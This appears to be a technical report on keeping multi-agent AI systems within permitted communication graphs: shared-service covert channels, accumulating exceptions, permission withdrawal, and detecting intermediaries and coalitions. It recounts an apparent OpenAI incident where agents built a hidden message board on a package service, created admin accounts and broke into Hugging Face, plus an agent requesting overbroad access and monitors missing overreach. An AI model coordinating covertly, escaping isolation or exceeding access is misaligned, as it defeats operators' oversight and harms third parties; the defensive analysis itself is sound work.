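Operators should test what agents can leave behind in a service. Suppose all twelve purchasing agents install software from one repository. The operator can run a test agent with R2's permissions and have it leave a harmless marker with every operation the service allows, including naming and requesting things. A second test agent, with P3's permissions, then looks for the markers. If it finds one, R2 can reach P3. If all twelve agents also have the same access, all 48 forbidden pairs are open. The test is worth repeating after each update, because a new version may add ways to leave text.

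The most direct fix is to give each cell its own copy of the repository, so that each copy connects only agents that are already allowed to talk to each other. If the copies fetched packages from a common store that records requests, one cell could still see what another had requested. To prevent this, a program that the agents cannot influence could fill all three copies from an approved list.

With a fixed list, an agent that needs an unlisted package has to wait for approval or give up. Agents first turned to the board because they had tasks they could not complete, so a stricter repository may give them more reason to look for other routes. Operators can reduce this pressure by checking that tasks are solvable, limiting how long agents keep trying, and giving them an approved way to report that something is missing. OpenAI's data suggest that the first two measures would help. The third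 is untested, though some agents did note that they had nobody to tell.

Individual credentials make it easier to tell which agent wrote an entry and to withdraw one agent's access, but they don't by themselves stop two agents from reading and writing in the same place.

Stored material also needs an expiry date. Agents could not have found old secrets on 19 July if OpenAI had emptied the service between runs. Investigators need a copy of the deleted material, but they can keep it where agents have no access.

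Another check is to compare a service's contents with its purpose. The part of the package service that held the main board had about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million of these were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent each other. From an initial inspection, Wijk and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use. A regular count of entries that matched no real package would probably have shown that something was wrong. The copy dates from the end of the incident, so it doesn't show how early the count would have become unusual.

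Responders also have to know what to do with the result. In June, they correctly identified the board but did not treat it as a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is now developing rules for which problems staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. Such a rule would let responders act on the communication itself, even before they find a break-in.

OpenAI has also announced changes against indirect paths, meaning routes that reach a forbidden destination through some other system:

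- It is restricting outbound connections to approved destinations and limiting alternative paths through shared services, cloud systems and private network links.
- It prohibits direct and indirect internet access for high-risk workloads, apart from a service that supplies stored copies of web content for specific tasks.
- It places these workloads behind two independent layers of network controls and is adding measures to stop them from changing their own network boundaries.
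- It is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.
- It is building tools that use its own models to test regularly whether the controls hold.

The testing addresses a problem similar to erosion. OpenAI notes that security gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, so checking a guarantee once is not enough.

Most of these measures concern routes from a sandbox to the internet or to other systems. They would have made the attack on Hugging Face harder, but blocking those routes does not by itself stop two sandboxes from exchanging messages through a service that both are allowed to use. Only isolating supporting services addresses that directly, and OpenAI does not describe how it will separate each service's users. Several of the measures are still in progress, and OpenAI has published no test results for them. The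 service that supplies stored web content needs the same examination as the package repository, starting with whether one agent's requests leave anything that another agent can see.

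## Granting exceptions and withdrawing them

Operators can also open forbidden routes by approving exceptions, each for a sensible reason. Suppose payer Q3 often has to ask who placed an order, so an operator lets it write to buyer P2. A month later, auditor R4 needs to ask about missing payment records, and another operator lets it write to payer Q2. In the original purchasing system, the first link alone would open 16 forbidden pairs from payers to buyers, and the second alone would open 16 from auditors to payers. Together they open all 48, because auditors can now reach buyers through the payers, which adds 16 pairs that were in neither request.

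The benefit of each exception is immediate and easy to see. Q3 gets its answer the same day, and the team that asked for the link is grateful. The extra routes cause no visible trouble until somebody uses them, and the harm may then fall on a team that took no part in either request. No team has a limit on reachable pairs, so nobody has to account for adding more.

### How separate exceptions join up

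Suppose a larger company runs 40 cells with no links between them, and its agents relay whatever they receive. A two-way exception between two cells makes them a cluster in which every agent can reach every other. An exception that connects a cluster of *a* cells to a separate cluster of *b* cells opens 2*ab* ordered pairs of cells. The company's first exception therefore opens 2 pairs, while a later one between two clusters of ten cells opens 200, even though the two requests may look the same.

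Suppose each exception connects a pair of cells chosen uniformly at random. Random-graph theory predicts that a large cluster starts to appear near 40/2 = 20 exceptions. Each exception has two ends, so at that point the average cell has one exception. Once the average exceeds one, each cell on a chain of exceptions leads to more than one further cell on average, so the chain can keep growing instead of ending soon.

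The last cells to join are usually those with no exceptions. After m exceptions, about 40 × e^(−2m/40) cells have none, and this number falls to one when m = (40/2) × ln 40 ≈ 74. The 40 cells therefore become a single cluster at around 74 exceptions, though the chance that they are all connected at exactly 74 is slightly below one half.

Exceptions join cells faster when they share a hub. If k exceptions connect one hub cell to k other cells, they form a cluster of k + 1 cells, so 39 exceptions are enough to join all 40.

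| Exceptions | Largest cluster if placed at random (approximate) | Cluster if all go to one hub |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 cells | 11 cells |
| 20 | 10 cells | 21 cells |
| 30 | 23 cells | 31 cells |
| 39 | 31 cells | 40 cells |
| 74 | 39 or 40 cells | 40 cells |

Real exceptions are not random. Many teams want access to the same few agents and services, which brings the result closer to the hub. Two cells that work together may also request repeated exceptions between themselves, and those after the first join nothing new. If exceptions are one-way, about twice as many are needed. A large cluster whose cells can all reach each other starts to appear near 40 exceptions and includes every cell near 148. But these figures assume that the cells start with no links. In the purchasing company, the single link from R2 to P3 was enough to join all three.

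### Why operators keep granting them

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offers a general model of how organisations drift towards accidents. In his model, work moves within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Management pushes for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move work towards the limit of safe performance. Everyday variation in how people do their jobs gives them many chances to find easier and cheaper ways of working.

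Multiple defences can hide this movement, because when somebody breaches one, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. How far one person can safely go therefore depends on which defences other people have already breached. Rasmussen illustrates this with the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Separate departments had each made decisions about loading, passengers and schedules to save money, and none could see how those decisions combined. An operator approving R4's link is in a similar position if the record of Q3's link is in somebody else's files.

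Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, calls a related process practical drift. His publisher, Princeton University Press, defines it as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Snook developed the idea to explain a 1994 accident in which two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters in a no-fly zone, killing 26 peacekeepers. Leveson, Allen and Storey examine the same accident in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*.

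*Practical drift and writing safety rules* (Leemann, 2011) summarises the stages of Snook's model. People first follow rules written for a closely coordinated organisation. Day to day, its groups depend on each other less than the rules assume, so each group adapts the rules to its own work while assuming that everybody else still follows the original ones. This does no harm until some event makes the groups depend on each other again. Snook adds that tighter rules leave room for larger drift, which suggests that a very strict permitted graph may produce more exceptions than a slightly looser one.

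Both models come from studying accidents in organisations that drifted and then failed, so we can't use them to estimate how many organisations drift without harm or how quickly drift usually happens. They apply fairly well to the people who grant exceptions, because those people also face requests from colleagues, save effort by agreeing and rarely see the whole system.

The comparison with agents is inexact in several ways. Practical drift opens a gap between the rules and what people do, which an auditor can look for. An approved exception changes the rules as well, so an auditor who compares traffic with the approved links will find nothing wrong. Agents can also exploit an open route much faster than an organisation changes its habits, as hundreds did within hours on the OpenAI message board.

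Rasmussen expects people to use up any extra safety margin, and he expects safety campaigns to work only while the pressure continues. He thinks making the boundary visible to the people working near it is more promising. That would be difficult for a ferry company, but operators of agents can calculate where the boundary lies, so a gateway's approval screen could show how many forbidden pairs a new link would open.

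### Evidence from firewalls

Firewall rules, which specify what network traffic to let through, give some idea of what long lists of permissions look like in practice. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) examined 84 sets of rules that companies were using between 2003 and 2005, checking for 36 kinds of error, all violations of common security guidelines. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule allowing some source to reach any destination with any service. In 42%, outsiders could reach Microsoft file-sharing services that worms often attacked.

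Larger configurations had more errors. For one of the two brands, Wool measured complexity C by multiplying the number of rules by the number of network connections on the firewall, then adding the number of named addresses and groups. For the other, he used the length of the configuration file minus 50 lines. Across both brands, the number of kinds of error was roughly

8 × log₁₀(C) − 10,

which gives 14 when C is 1,000 and 22 when C is 10,000. Wool's smaller study from 2004, which covered 37 sets of rules and 12 kinds of error, had also found more errors in complex configurations. It had found slightly fewer errors in newer software versions too, but the larger study found no such improvement.

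Wool recommends giving a new network its own small firewall instead of connecting it to the main one. His formula shows why this might help. It predicts 14 errors for a firewall with 100 rules and 10 connections, which has a complexity of at least 1,000. If the same rules are split among ten firewalls with two connections each, each firewall has a complexity of about 20, ignoring named addresses, and the formula predicts about four errors in total. This assumes that complexity causes the errors, which a correlation can't prove. Giving each cell of agents its own gateway would apply the same advice.

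The companies in the sample had bought software to analyse their firewalls, so their rules may have been unusually messy, as Wool acknowledges. He also examined each configuration only once and didn't record which rules had started as exceptions. He found that very broad permissions were common and that large rule lists were hard to keep in order, which is consistent with exceptions building up over time but doesn't measure that buildup.

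### Evidence from agents' requests for approval

More recent evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are probably harmless.

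An experiment gives better evidence of carelessness. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the dangerous request appeared at a random point, so testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early. Even so, a request for a forbidden link would usually look much less alarming than these commands.

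Users also grant standing permissions so that the agent stops asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. For 5% of users, the rule allowed every command. Another 43% had allowed a programming language such as Python, which has practically the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. These figures come closer than Wool's study to showing that permissions accumulate. But they count users with at least one rule, so we can't tell how many rules each user had or how often people removed them.

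Experience seems to make people approve more freely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they had changed how they supervised the agent rather than stopped supervising it. That approach may work for a long programming task, where a user can stop and correct the agent partway through. It works less well for a forbidden link, because one message can carry an audit plan across before anybody interrupts.

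Handing approvals to a second model reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, though Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded what its user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said or approved earlier for consent. Operators can make the same mistake by treating permission for R4 to ask about one payment as permission to ask about all of them. The reviewer caused little delay, since it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

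### Choosing the terms of an exception

An operator can limit the damage by attaching conditions to each exception. The drawbacks in the table are inferred from how each condition works, not measured.

| Condition | What it limits | Cost in delayed work |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Which agents and operations the exception covers | The team has to ask again whenever the task changes |
| Expiry date | How many exceptions are open at once | Work stops if the task overruns and nobody has renewed the exception |
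| Named owner | How many exceptions stay open because nobody feels responsible | Requests and renewals wait while the owner is away |
| Limit on newly reachable forbidden pairs | How much one exception can add to the effective graph | Some urgent requests have to wait for a different solution |
| Regular review of the total | How far the whole graph has moved from the permitted one | Staff spend time on the review, and closing exceptions interrupts work that relies on them |

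The scope of an exception needs checking because agents and operators may choose a broad permission for convenience. In one incident at Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Permissions can also be limited to a number of uses. The system Zhang describes supports this, along with expiry dates and single-action approvals. A single-use link would suit R4 if it has only one question. The link would still open the same forbidden pairs while it existed, so the operator should run the search for it as for any other link.

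If the company with 40 cells grants five exceptions a week and each expires after four weeks, about 20 are open at any time, enough for a large cluster to start forming. If they expire after two weeks, only ten are open. If one task in four overruns and each renewal takes a day, the company loses about 1.25 days of work a week.

Expiry helps less when agents have long memories. Suppose an exception lasts four weeks and agents retain what they read for another eight weeks after it closes. The search should then include every exception from the past 12 weeks, about 60 in total, unless the operator clears the agents' memories more often.

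A limit on how many forbidden pairs an exception can make reachable directly limits the size of clusters. If the company refuses any exception that would open more than 8 ordered pairs of cells, the largest cluster an exception can create has five cells, formed by joining one cell to a cluster of four. Two clusters of two can also join, but no larger combination is allowed. At worst, the 40 cells form eight clusters of five, which opens 160 of the 1,560 ordered pairs between cells. The operator has to calculate the increase from the current graph. In the purchasing company, R4's link opens 16 pairs if Q3's link is closed but 32 if it is open, so a limit of 20 would allow either link alone but not both.

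This limit stops working once the graph has eroded. When every pair is reachable, another exception opens no new pairs, so it passes the test. A review of the total avoids this by comparing the current graph with the permitted one. The reviewer must also consider exceptions together when deciding which to close. Suppose Q3 may write to P2 and Q4 may write to P1. If closing either link alone leaves the same pairs reachable, each link's owner can truthfully say that closing it would not cut off any pair.

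### What remains after withdrawal

Closing a link stops new messages from crossing it, but information that has already crossed can keep spreading. Suppose R2 may write to P3 for one day, and every agent shares what it knows once a day.

| Day | Exception | Agents that newly receive R2's note |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Open | P3 |
| Tuesday | Closed | P1, P2 and P4 |
| Wednesday | Closed | Q1 |
| Thursday | Closed | Q2, Q3 and Q4 |

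By Thursday, all eight buyers and payers have the note. The policy permits every link that carried it after Monday, so the gateway doesn't stop it. Zhang uses labels that stay on the data, but doesn't claim they prevent a trusted recipient from passing the data on after delivery.

Credentials can also keep working after an exception ends. If the operator gave R2 a password for the buyers' folder, R2 may have saved a copy in its notes or given one to a helper. Deleting R2's account doesn't help if the password also works from another account. The operator has to change the password, which interrupts every agent that uses it legitimately.

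An agent may also remember whom it can ask. If P3 has learned that R2 answers audit questions, it has a reason to look for another way to reach R2 after the link closes. In the OpenAI incident, agents soon started new boards on the rebuilt service.

Restoring an agent from a copy saved before the exception would remove what the agent has learned since, along with its legitimate work from that period. Other agents may still hold the information, so the operator would have to restore them as well. Restoring a copy saved during the exception may bring back the withdrawn permission. In Zhang's system, a later withdrawal overrides the permissions in a saved copy.

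Some products suspend permissions without withdrawing them. When a Claude Code user switches on automatic review, the program stops applying very broad permission rules but leaves them in the settings file. The rules apply again as soon as the user switches modes. An operator who tested the agent only under automatic review would not see them take effect.

### Keeping track of withdrawn permissions

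To withdraw a permission correctly, a system needs to know where each agent got it. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a list of current permissions is not enough. Suppose an operator lets R1 write to an archive and R1 passes the permission on to R2. In a second version, the operator also gives R2 the permission directly. Both agents can write to the archive in either version, so the lists are identical. But if the operator then withdraws R1's permission, R2 should lose access in the first version and keep it in the second.

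Choi and colleagues prove that, with N agents and one permission, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different sets of grants can give the same picture of who can reach whom through delegation, yet require different decisions after some future withdrawal. For twelve agents, that is 2^66, or about 7 × 10^19.

The necessary information still takes little storage. If nobody ever withdraws a permission, the system needs only one bit per agent, or 12 bits, to record who has it. To handle every possible withdrawal under the simplest rules, it needs about N² = 144 bits (18 bytes), one for each grant that the operator or an agent could make. But the system has to record each grant when it happens, because nobody can later work out the grants from the current permissions alone.

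The effect of a withdrawal also depends on what happens to permissions the agent has passed on. Under what Choi and colleagues call the persistent-edge rule, the system removes only the grant the operator names. Grants further down the chain stop working if they have lost their only source, but they stay in the records. Suppose R2 has given its helper H2 permission to write to the buyers' folder, and the operator then withdraws R2's permission. H2 loses access. If the operator gives R2 the permission again three months later for a different task, H2 regains access without anyone approving it. Under the cascading rule, the system deletes H2's grant at the first withdrawal, so R2 would have to grant it again. This is safer for temporary exceptions, but helpers with legitimate work have to wait for new grants each time.

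Leaving these decisions to the agents would be risky. Choi and colleagues tested four open-weight language models on 16 pairs of cases. The cases in each pair had the same current permissions, the same withdrawal and the same question, but opposite correct answers. With only a short extract from the history, the models answered both cases correctly in at most 2 of the 16 pairs. This test is demanding because the extract may leave out the grant that decides the answer. When a trusted program also supplied the correct decision, the models got 15 or 16 pairs right. In separate tests, models sometimes answered wrongly even when their own notes contained enough information to answer correctly.

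Telling agents that an exception has ended therefore does not reliably end it. A program outside the agents should keep the record of granted exceptions and check every action against it. Choi and colleagues tested such a check, and it stopped unauthorised actions from taking effect even when the model proposed them.

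## Finding agents that have become intermediaries

A complete record of grants does not show which agents carry information between others. An intermediary is an agent or service through which others exchange information that they could not exchange directly. Some intermediaries exist by design, such as an orchestrator that relays results, or Q1, which passes payment records to R1. Others emerge when an agent ends up with links to two groups, as R2 does once it can write to P3.

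### How intermediaries emerge

In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) watched intermediaries form among four copies of the same model. Each agent held some of the facts needed for a decision and could either read one message or give that right to another agent. With Qwen3.8-27B, one agent collected enough of these rights to read every fact in 34.5% of runs. Allowing transfers raised the group's accuracy from 49.6% to 67.7%. When the researchers capped how much any agent could read, the agents built relays instead, mostly trees with two levels.

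The result depends heavily on the model. Four of the other five models never formed such a hub, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 4.5% of runs. The rules also allowed the transfers, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would relay over forbidden links. But all four agents had the same permissions, so nobody could have predicted from those permissions which one would become the hub.

Similar positions appear in larger groups. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that 63.0% of agents stayed in a single community while a few were active in many. Those few could relay information between communities, though being active in several does not prove that they did.

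### The confused deputy

An agent can also become an intermediary by using its own permissions to carry out somebody else's request. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare that did this. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

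The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to keep them apart. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. Similarly, R2 could pass on R1's questions harmlessly until the link to P3 opened. Now, if R1 asks R2 to find out who placed an order, R2 writes to P3 under its own permission, and the gateway lets the message through although R1 has no right to contact P3.

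Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to have the user hand over a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits writing to it. The compiler then uses the user's capability for the user's output and its own for the statistics. For R2, the gateway could check the permissions of whoever made the original request, and R1 has no permission for P3. This protects less well with language models, because R2 can rephrase R1's question and send it as its own.

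### Computing which agents matter

Betweenness centrality measures how often an agent lies on the shortest routes between others. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026) gives the standard definition, which goes back to Freeman in 1977:

g(v) = Σ n_st(v) / n_st.

The sum covers every pair of other agents s and t with a route between them. Here n_st is the number of shortest routes from s to t, and n_st(v) is the number of those that pass through v.

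On the first day, P2, P3 and P4 can reach the four payers and four auditors only through P1, so P1 scores 3 × 8 = 24. Q1 connects the four buyers to the other three payers (12 pairs) and to the four auditors (16), and the other three payers to the four auditors (12), so it scores 40. R1 connects the eight buyers and payers to the other three auditors, so it scores 24. Every other agent scores 0.

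The link from R2 to P3 leaves these routes unchanged and adds routes for the 48 forbidden pairs.

| Agent | Score on the first day | Score after the link | Part of the new score from forbidden pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 40 | 64 | 24 |
| P1 | 24 | 40 | 16 |
| R1 | 24 | 40 | 16 |
| R2 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| P3 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Each of the other seven | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Q1 still has the highest total, so an operator who looks only at the top of the list would miss the change. Counting only forbidden pairs puts R2 and P3 first. Counting links would not help much, since R2 has only one more link than R3, which scores 0.

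*Selective Control under Noisy Perception* ignores the direction of links when it computes betweenness. Doing so here would be a mistake, because the new link would also count as a shortcut from buyers to auditors.

A cut vertex is a point whose removal splits a graph into separate parts. The usual definition also ignores the direction of links. Under it, P1, Q1 and R1 are cut vertices on the first day, but only Q1 is after the new link closes the loop. The test would find fewer critical agents after the erosion and would never flag R2 or P3.

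A better test is to delete each agent in turn, as in the deletion test for checkpoints, and count how many pairs of remaining agents lose every route between them. In this example, the counts equal the betweenness scores because only one link leads from each cell to the next. They differ when there are alternative routes. If R4 may also write to P2, deleting R2 cuts off no pair, while R2's betweenness falls from 40 to 16.5. As with overlapping exceptions, the operator has to consider R2 and R4 together.

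### Comparing permissions with messages

These scores describe what agents could relay. R2 may ask P3 only its own questions and never pass on anything from R1. Another agent may have no link between cells at the gateway but still carry a lot of information between them through a folder that nobody listed. The operator should therefore compute the scores twice, once from permissions and once from logged messages, and investigate agents whose two scores differ widely.

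The log needs to record more than who contacted whom. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proposes recording each action and each output, such as a message or a plan, as a separate point with its own time. Links connect each output to the action that produced it and to any later action that used it. If R2 writes to P3 five times, the record contains five events, where an ordinary communication graph has one arrow.

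A graph of a whole day's messages doesn't record their order, so it can show a route that no message could have travelled, as with links that open on different days. A time-respecting path is a route on which each message leaves only after the previous one has arrived.

*The Structure of Information Pathways in a Social Communication Network* (Kossinets, Kleinberg and Watts, 2008) finds such paths in a single pass through a message log, using vector clocks, a method from distributed computing. For each participant, the method lists the latest time from which that participant could have information about each of the others. When a message arrives, the method updates each entry in the recipient's list to the later of the recipient's and sender's times, and sets the sender's entry to the time of the message. The check for relays in rewired pipelines keeps a version of this list without the times.

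| Time | Message | Newest information the recipient could have from R1 | Newest information the recipient could have from R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | R2 to P3 | None | 09:00 |
| 10:00 | R1 to R2 | 10:00 | Its own |
| 11:00 | P3 to P1 | None | 09:00 |
| 12:00 | R2 to P3 | 10:00 | 12:00 |
| 13:00 | P3 to P1 | 10:00 | 12:00 |

If P1 acts on the audit plan at 11:30, the plan cannot have come from R1 through these messages, but by 13:00 it could have. *Link Prediction with Social Vector Clocks* (2013) warns that the lists take up a lot of space in large networks, because everyone needs an entry for everyone else. Twelve agents need 144 entries, and 1,200 agents need 1.44 million, which is still manageable.

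Kossinets and colleagues applied the method to two years of email at a university with 8,160 staff. Among the most active fifth of users, two people were typically three steps apart in the ordinary graph, but the typical delay before information could travel between them was 7.5 days. Agents usually reply much faster, so the 7.5-day figure doesn't apply to them.

The method shows when information could have travelled, not whether it did. It can also wrongly rule out a route if the log is incomplete, because messages may leave the logged group and return, as Kossinets and colleagues point out. If agents communicate through a shared service, the log must include the time of each read as well as each write.

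### Tracing content

Message content can reveal a relay that doesn't appear in the list of links. The operator could put an invented invoice number in R1's audit plan and search every agent's messages and notes for it. If the number appears in P1's notes, it reached P1 from the plan by some route. If the operator gave R2 and R3 copies with different numbers, the number found would also show whose copy it came from.

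*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording where agents' outputs come from, treats derivation as transitive. If a summary derives from the audit plan and P1's note derives from the summary, then the note derives from the plan. This works only if the system records each step. A program can log everything that was in an agent's prompt when the agent wrote something, but the log will include material the agent never used.

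A search for exact text misses paraphrases, and a summary may drop the invented number while keeping the fact that matters. Capable intermediaries may well paraphrase or summarize. In one task reported by He and colleagues, the Qwen agents gave their reading rights to a single agent, which then posted an analysis of the facts. Agents running on two other models forwarded individual facts, which would be easier to match.

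The operator can look for an effect on behaviour instead. Suppose a coin toss decides in each of 20 test runs whether R1 will audit supplier A or supplier B, and the operator records whose paperwork the buyers tidy up first. Chance alone would lead them to start with the audited supplier in at least 16 runs only about 0.6% of the time. The test works however the agents word their messages, but it doesn't show which route the information took, and it requires a secret that affects what the buyers do.

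Agents' outputs may also partly reveal the route information took. In their survey of graph-mediated systems, Liu and colleagues mention an attack that infers communication links from what agents produce. An operator could use the same idea defensively.

### What graph-based diagnosis has measured

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program could recover a system's communication structure from its logs. The tool, MAScope, uses a language model to extract who controlled, used or answered whom, then labels the structure as layered, centralised, decentralised or a shared message pool. The label matched the declared structure in 93.8% of 851 logs from three frameworks.

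Most errors came from ChatDev, a framework whose agents are meant to work in a chain. MAScope sometimes labelled the chain as centralised because the first agent coordinated more than its specification suggested. The study counts these labels as wrong, but they may be the results an operator most needs, because they suggest that an agent has become an intermediary.

MAScope's accuracy fell to 76.5% on 408 logs from a single framework, where the log format could no longer reveal the structure. Shared message pools were hardest to recognise, at 56.9%. MAScope also works from an extract of about 4,000 tokens, and its model returns at most 24 relations, fewer than the purchasing company's 38 direct links, so it could easily miss a single relayed message.

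The same study gave the structure to a second model that sorted failures into 14 types. With the structure, a small model's score rose from 0.173 to 0.350 and a larger one's from 0.372 to 0.399, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed failures and false alarms. On a separate set of logs with planted faults, the gains were only 0.017 and 0.036. Each framework in the first set had only one structure, so part of the gain on that set may come from knowing how the framework usually fails. MAScope saves money by extracting the structure once and reusing it, but an operator looking for erosion would have to extract it again regularly.

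*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses a graph of messages over time to find agents that spread errors. The graph has a point for each agent in each round of discussion, with a numerical summary of what the agent wrote. A neural network learns to reconstruct the graph, and the method removes the agent that the network reconstructs worst. In tests with four agents running on GPT-3.5-turbo, the detection rate, which gives more weight to early rounds, ranged from 67% to 95%, depending on the task and the kind of error. Choosing one of the four agents at random would find a single attacker 25% of the time.

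Including earlier rounds did not always help. On maths problems with four agents, the version with history got 56.2% of answers right and the version without it got 49.3%. With seven agents, the version with history did worse, getting 45.5% right compared with 53.2%. Each test used only 100 questions, run three times. On a general-knowledge exam, the version with history did slightly better for every group size.

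Neither set of tests included an agent that carried accurate information between groups that were supposed to stay apart. GUARDIAN might not flag R2 for passing on a correct audit plan, because the message contains no error.

Two other designs address related problems. *SentinelAgent* (2025) builds the graph while the system runs and uses a language model to compare behaviour with security policies, and people review the results. *INFA-Guard* (2026) distinguishes agents that start an attack from those that pass it on, so an operator can block the first group and restore the second. That distinction would matter for R2 if R1 had started the exchange.

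### Whether central agents are just busy

Most central agents are probably just busy. Q1 has the highest score because the company designed the work that way, so an alarm about Q1 every morning would be useless. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* labels agents above a set percentile of betweenness as bridges. With 100 agents and a cutoff at the top tenth, that rule would flag about ten agents even if nothing had changed.

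*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses betweenness because it picks out connections between groups, while a simple count of links also gives high scores to agents with many contacts inside one group. P2 could send thousands of messages to other buyers and still score 0. The operator can avoid flagging Q1 by subtracting the first-day score and counting only forbidden pairs. The coin-toss test can then show whether audit information reaches the buyers.

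A busy intermediary can still be unsafe. R2 may pass on R1's questions only because its job is to answer colleagues, but P3 still learns what the auditors are looking at. The objection is a good reason not to assume bad intent, but it doesn't justify leaving the route open.

### Splitting, inspecting or cutting

Once the operator has confirmed that R2 connects the auditors to the buyers, there are several ways to respond.

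| Response | Forbidden pairs still reachable | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the link from R2 to P3 | 0 | Auditors can't ask about unclear orders |
| Keep that link, but stop other auditors writing to R2 | 8 | R2 no longer receives payment records |
| Split the role and give the questions to a new agent in the buyers' cell | 0 | The new agent can't base its questions on the audit |
| Send R2's questions through an inspected checkpoint | 48, all through the checkpoint | Inspection takes time and some information still gets through |

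The result depends heavily on which side the operator cuts. Cutting the link to P3 restores the original graph. Isolating R2 from messages sent by other auditors leaves eight forbidden pairs open, from R2 to every buyer and payer, and closes 11 permitted ones.

Splitting works only if the new agent receives nothing from the auditors. It can look for unclear orders itself, ask P3 about them, and send the answers forward through P1 and Q1. If R2 tells it what to ask, the route from R2 to P3 is open again.

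A checkpoint suits questions that only an auditor can ask. A program between R2 and P3 could accept only messages made up of an order number and one of five standard questions. With 200 open orders, R2 could still choose among 1,000 messages, so each could carry about 10 bits of information. R2's choice of order may also reveal what the audit will sample, so the program could mix in questions about randomly chosen orders.

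If the work needs an intermediary, a designed one may also perform better than one that emerges on its own. In the experiment by He and colleagues, a hub chosen in advance reached 86.3% accuracy using about as many tokens as 11 independent agents. The groups that could form their own hubs reached 67.7% and used as many tokens as 21 independent agents, because their agents used tokens negotiating and waiting.

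Removing an intermediary may also move the relaying elsewhere, as happened when He and colleagues capped how much each agent could read. The OpenAI message board had more than one coordinator. The operator should therefore recompute the scores after the change and check the message log again once the agents have had time to adapt.

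## Detecting erosion before a coalition forms

By the time an operator finds an intermediary in the message log, agents have already been in contact. Preventing a coalition requires an earlier warning and a response before the agents start working together.

### Four moments

A forbidden link can pass through four moments, each with its own signal.

| Moment | Signal | Example in the purchasing company | On OpenAI's package service |
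|---|---|---|---|
| A link becomes possible | A configuration change | An operator lets R2 write where P3 reads | No signal, because existing credentials already allowed it |
| An agent first uses it | An odd read or write | R2 leaves a note and P3 opens it | An agent asks others for a missing file on 12 May |
| Agents begin to coordinate | Structured exchange, such as replies and divided work | R2 and P3 agree that R2 will warn P3 before each audit | By 26 May, agents use information from the board to reach the internet |
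| They act | An outcome | Buyers tidy up only the paperwork that the auditors will check | Agents break into Hugging Face on 11 July |

A coalition exists once two or more agents start to coordinate on an aim nobody assigned. If R2 offers to warn P3 before audits, they form a coalition as soon as P3 accepts. Under this definition, an operator can prevent a coalition only by acting when the link opens or when an agent first uses it. An operator who detects structured exchange can still stop a coalition of two from growing to fifty, which is a more modest but probably more realistic goal.

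### The argument that detection can come in time

The argument has four premises:

1. Every new link leaves a record.
2. Somebody can tell that record from ordinary change.
3. Somebody acts on it.
4. The action takes effect before the agents recruit each other.

All four conditions have to hold for the same link. If each held for 90% of links, independently of the others, the operator would stop 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the links in time.

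### Records of new links

A log of permission changes won't show a link that was open from the start, such as the one behind the first OpenAI board. The agents could change settings only after gaining administrator access on 26 June. OpenAI says two new administrator accounts were created at 20:28 and 20:37 that day. Responders found an unauthorised account on 5 July, so even a change that left a clear record went unnoticed for nine days.

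It is easier to defend the weaker premise that every link leaves a record either when it opens or when an agent first uses it. OpenAI later dated the first file that an agent wrote to the service to 07:59 UTC on 20 April, 22 days before the first note. The rebuilt service also recorded an early warning when it rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses less than 12 hours after it came online. Agents started a new board about two days later.

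This premise still depends on the service logging reads as well as writes, and it doesn't cover signals that no service logs, such as delays in a shared queue.

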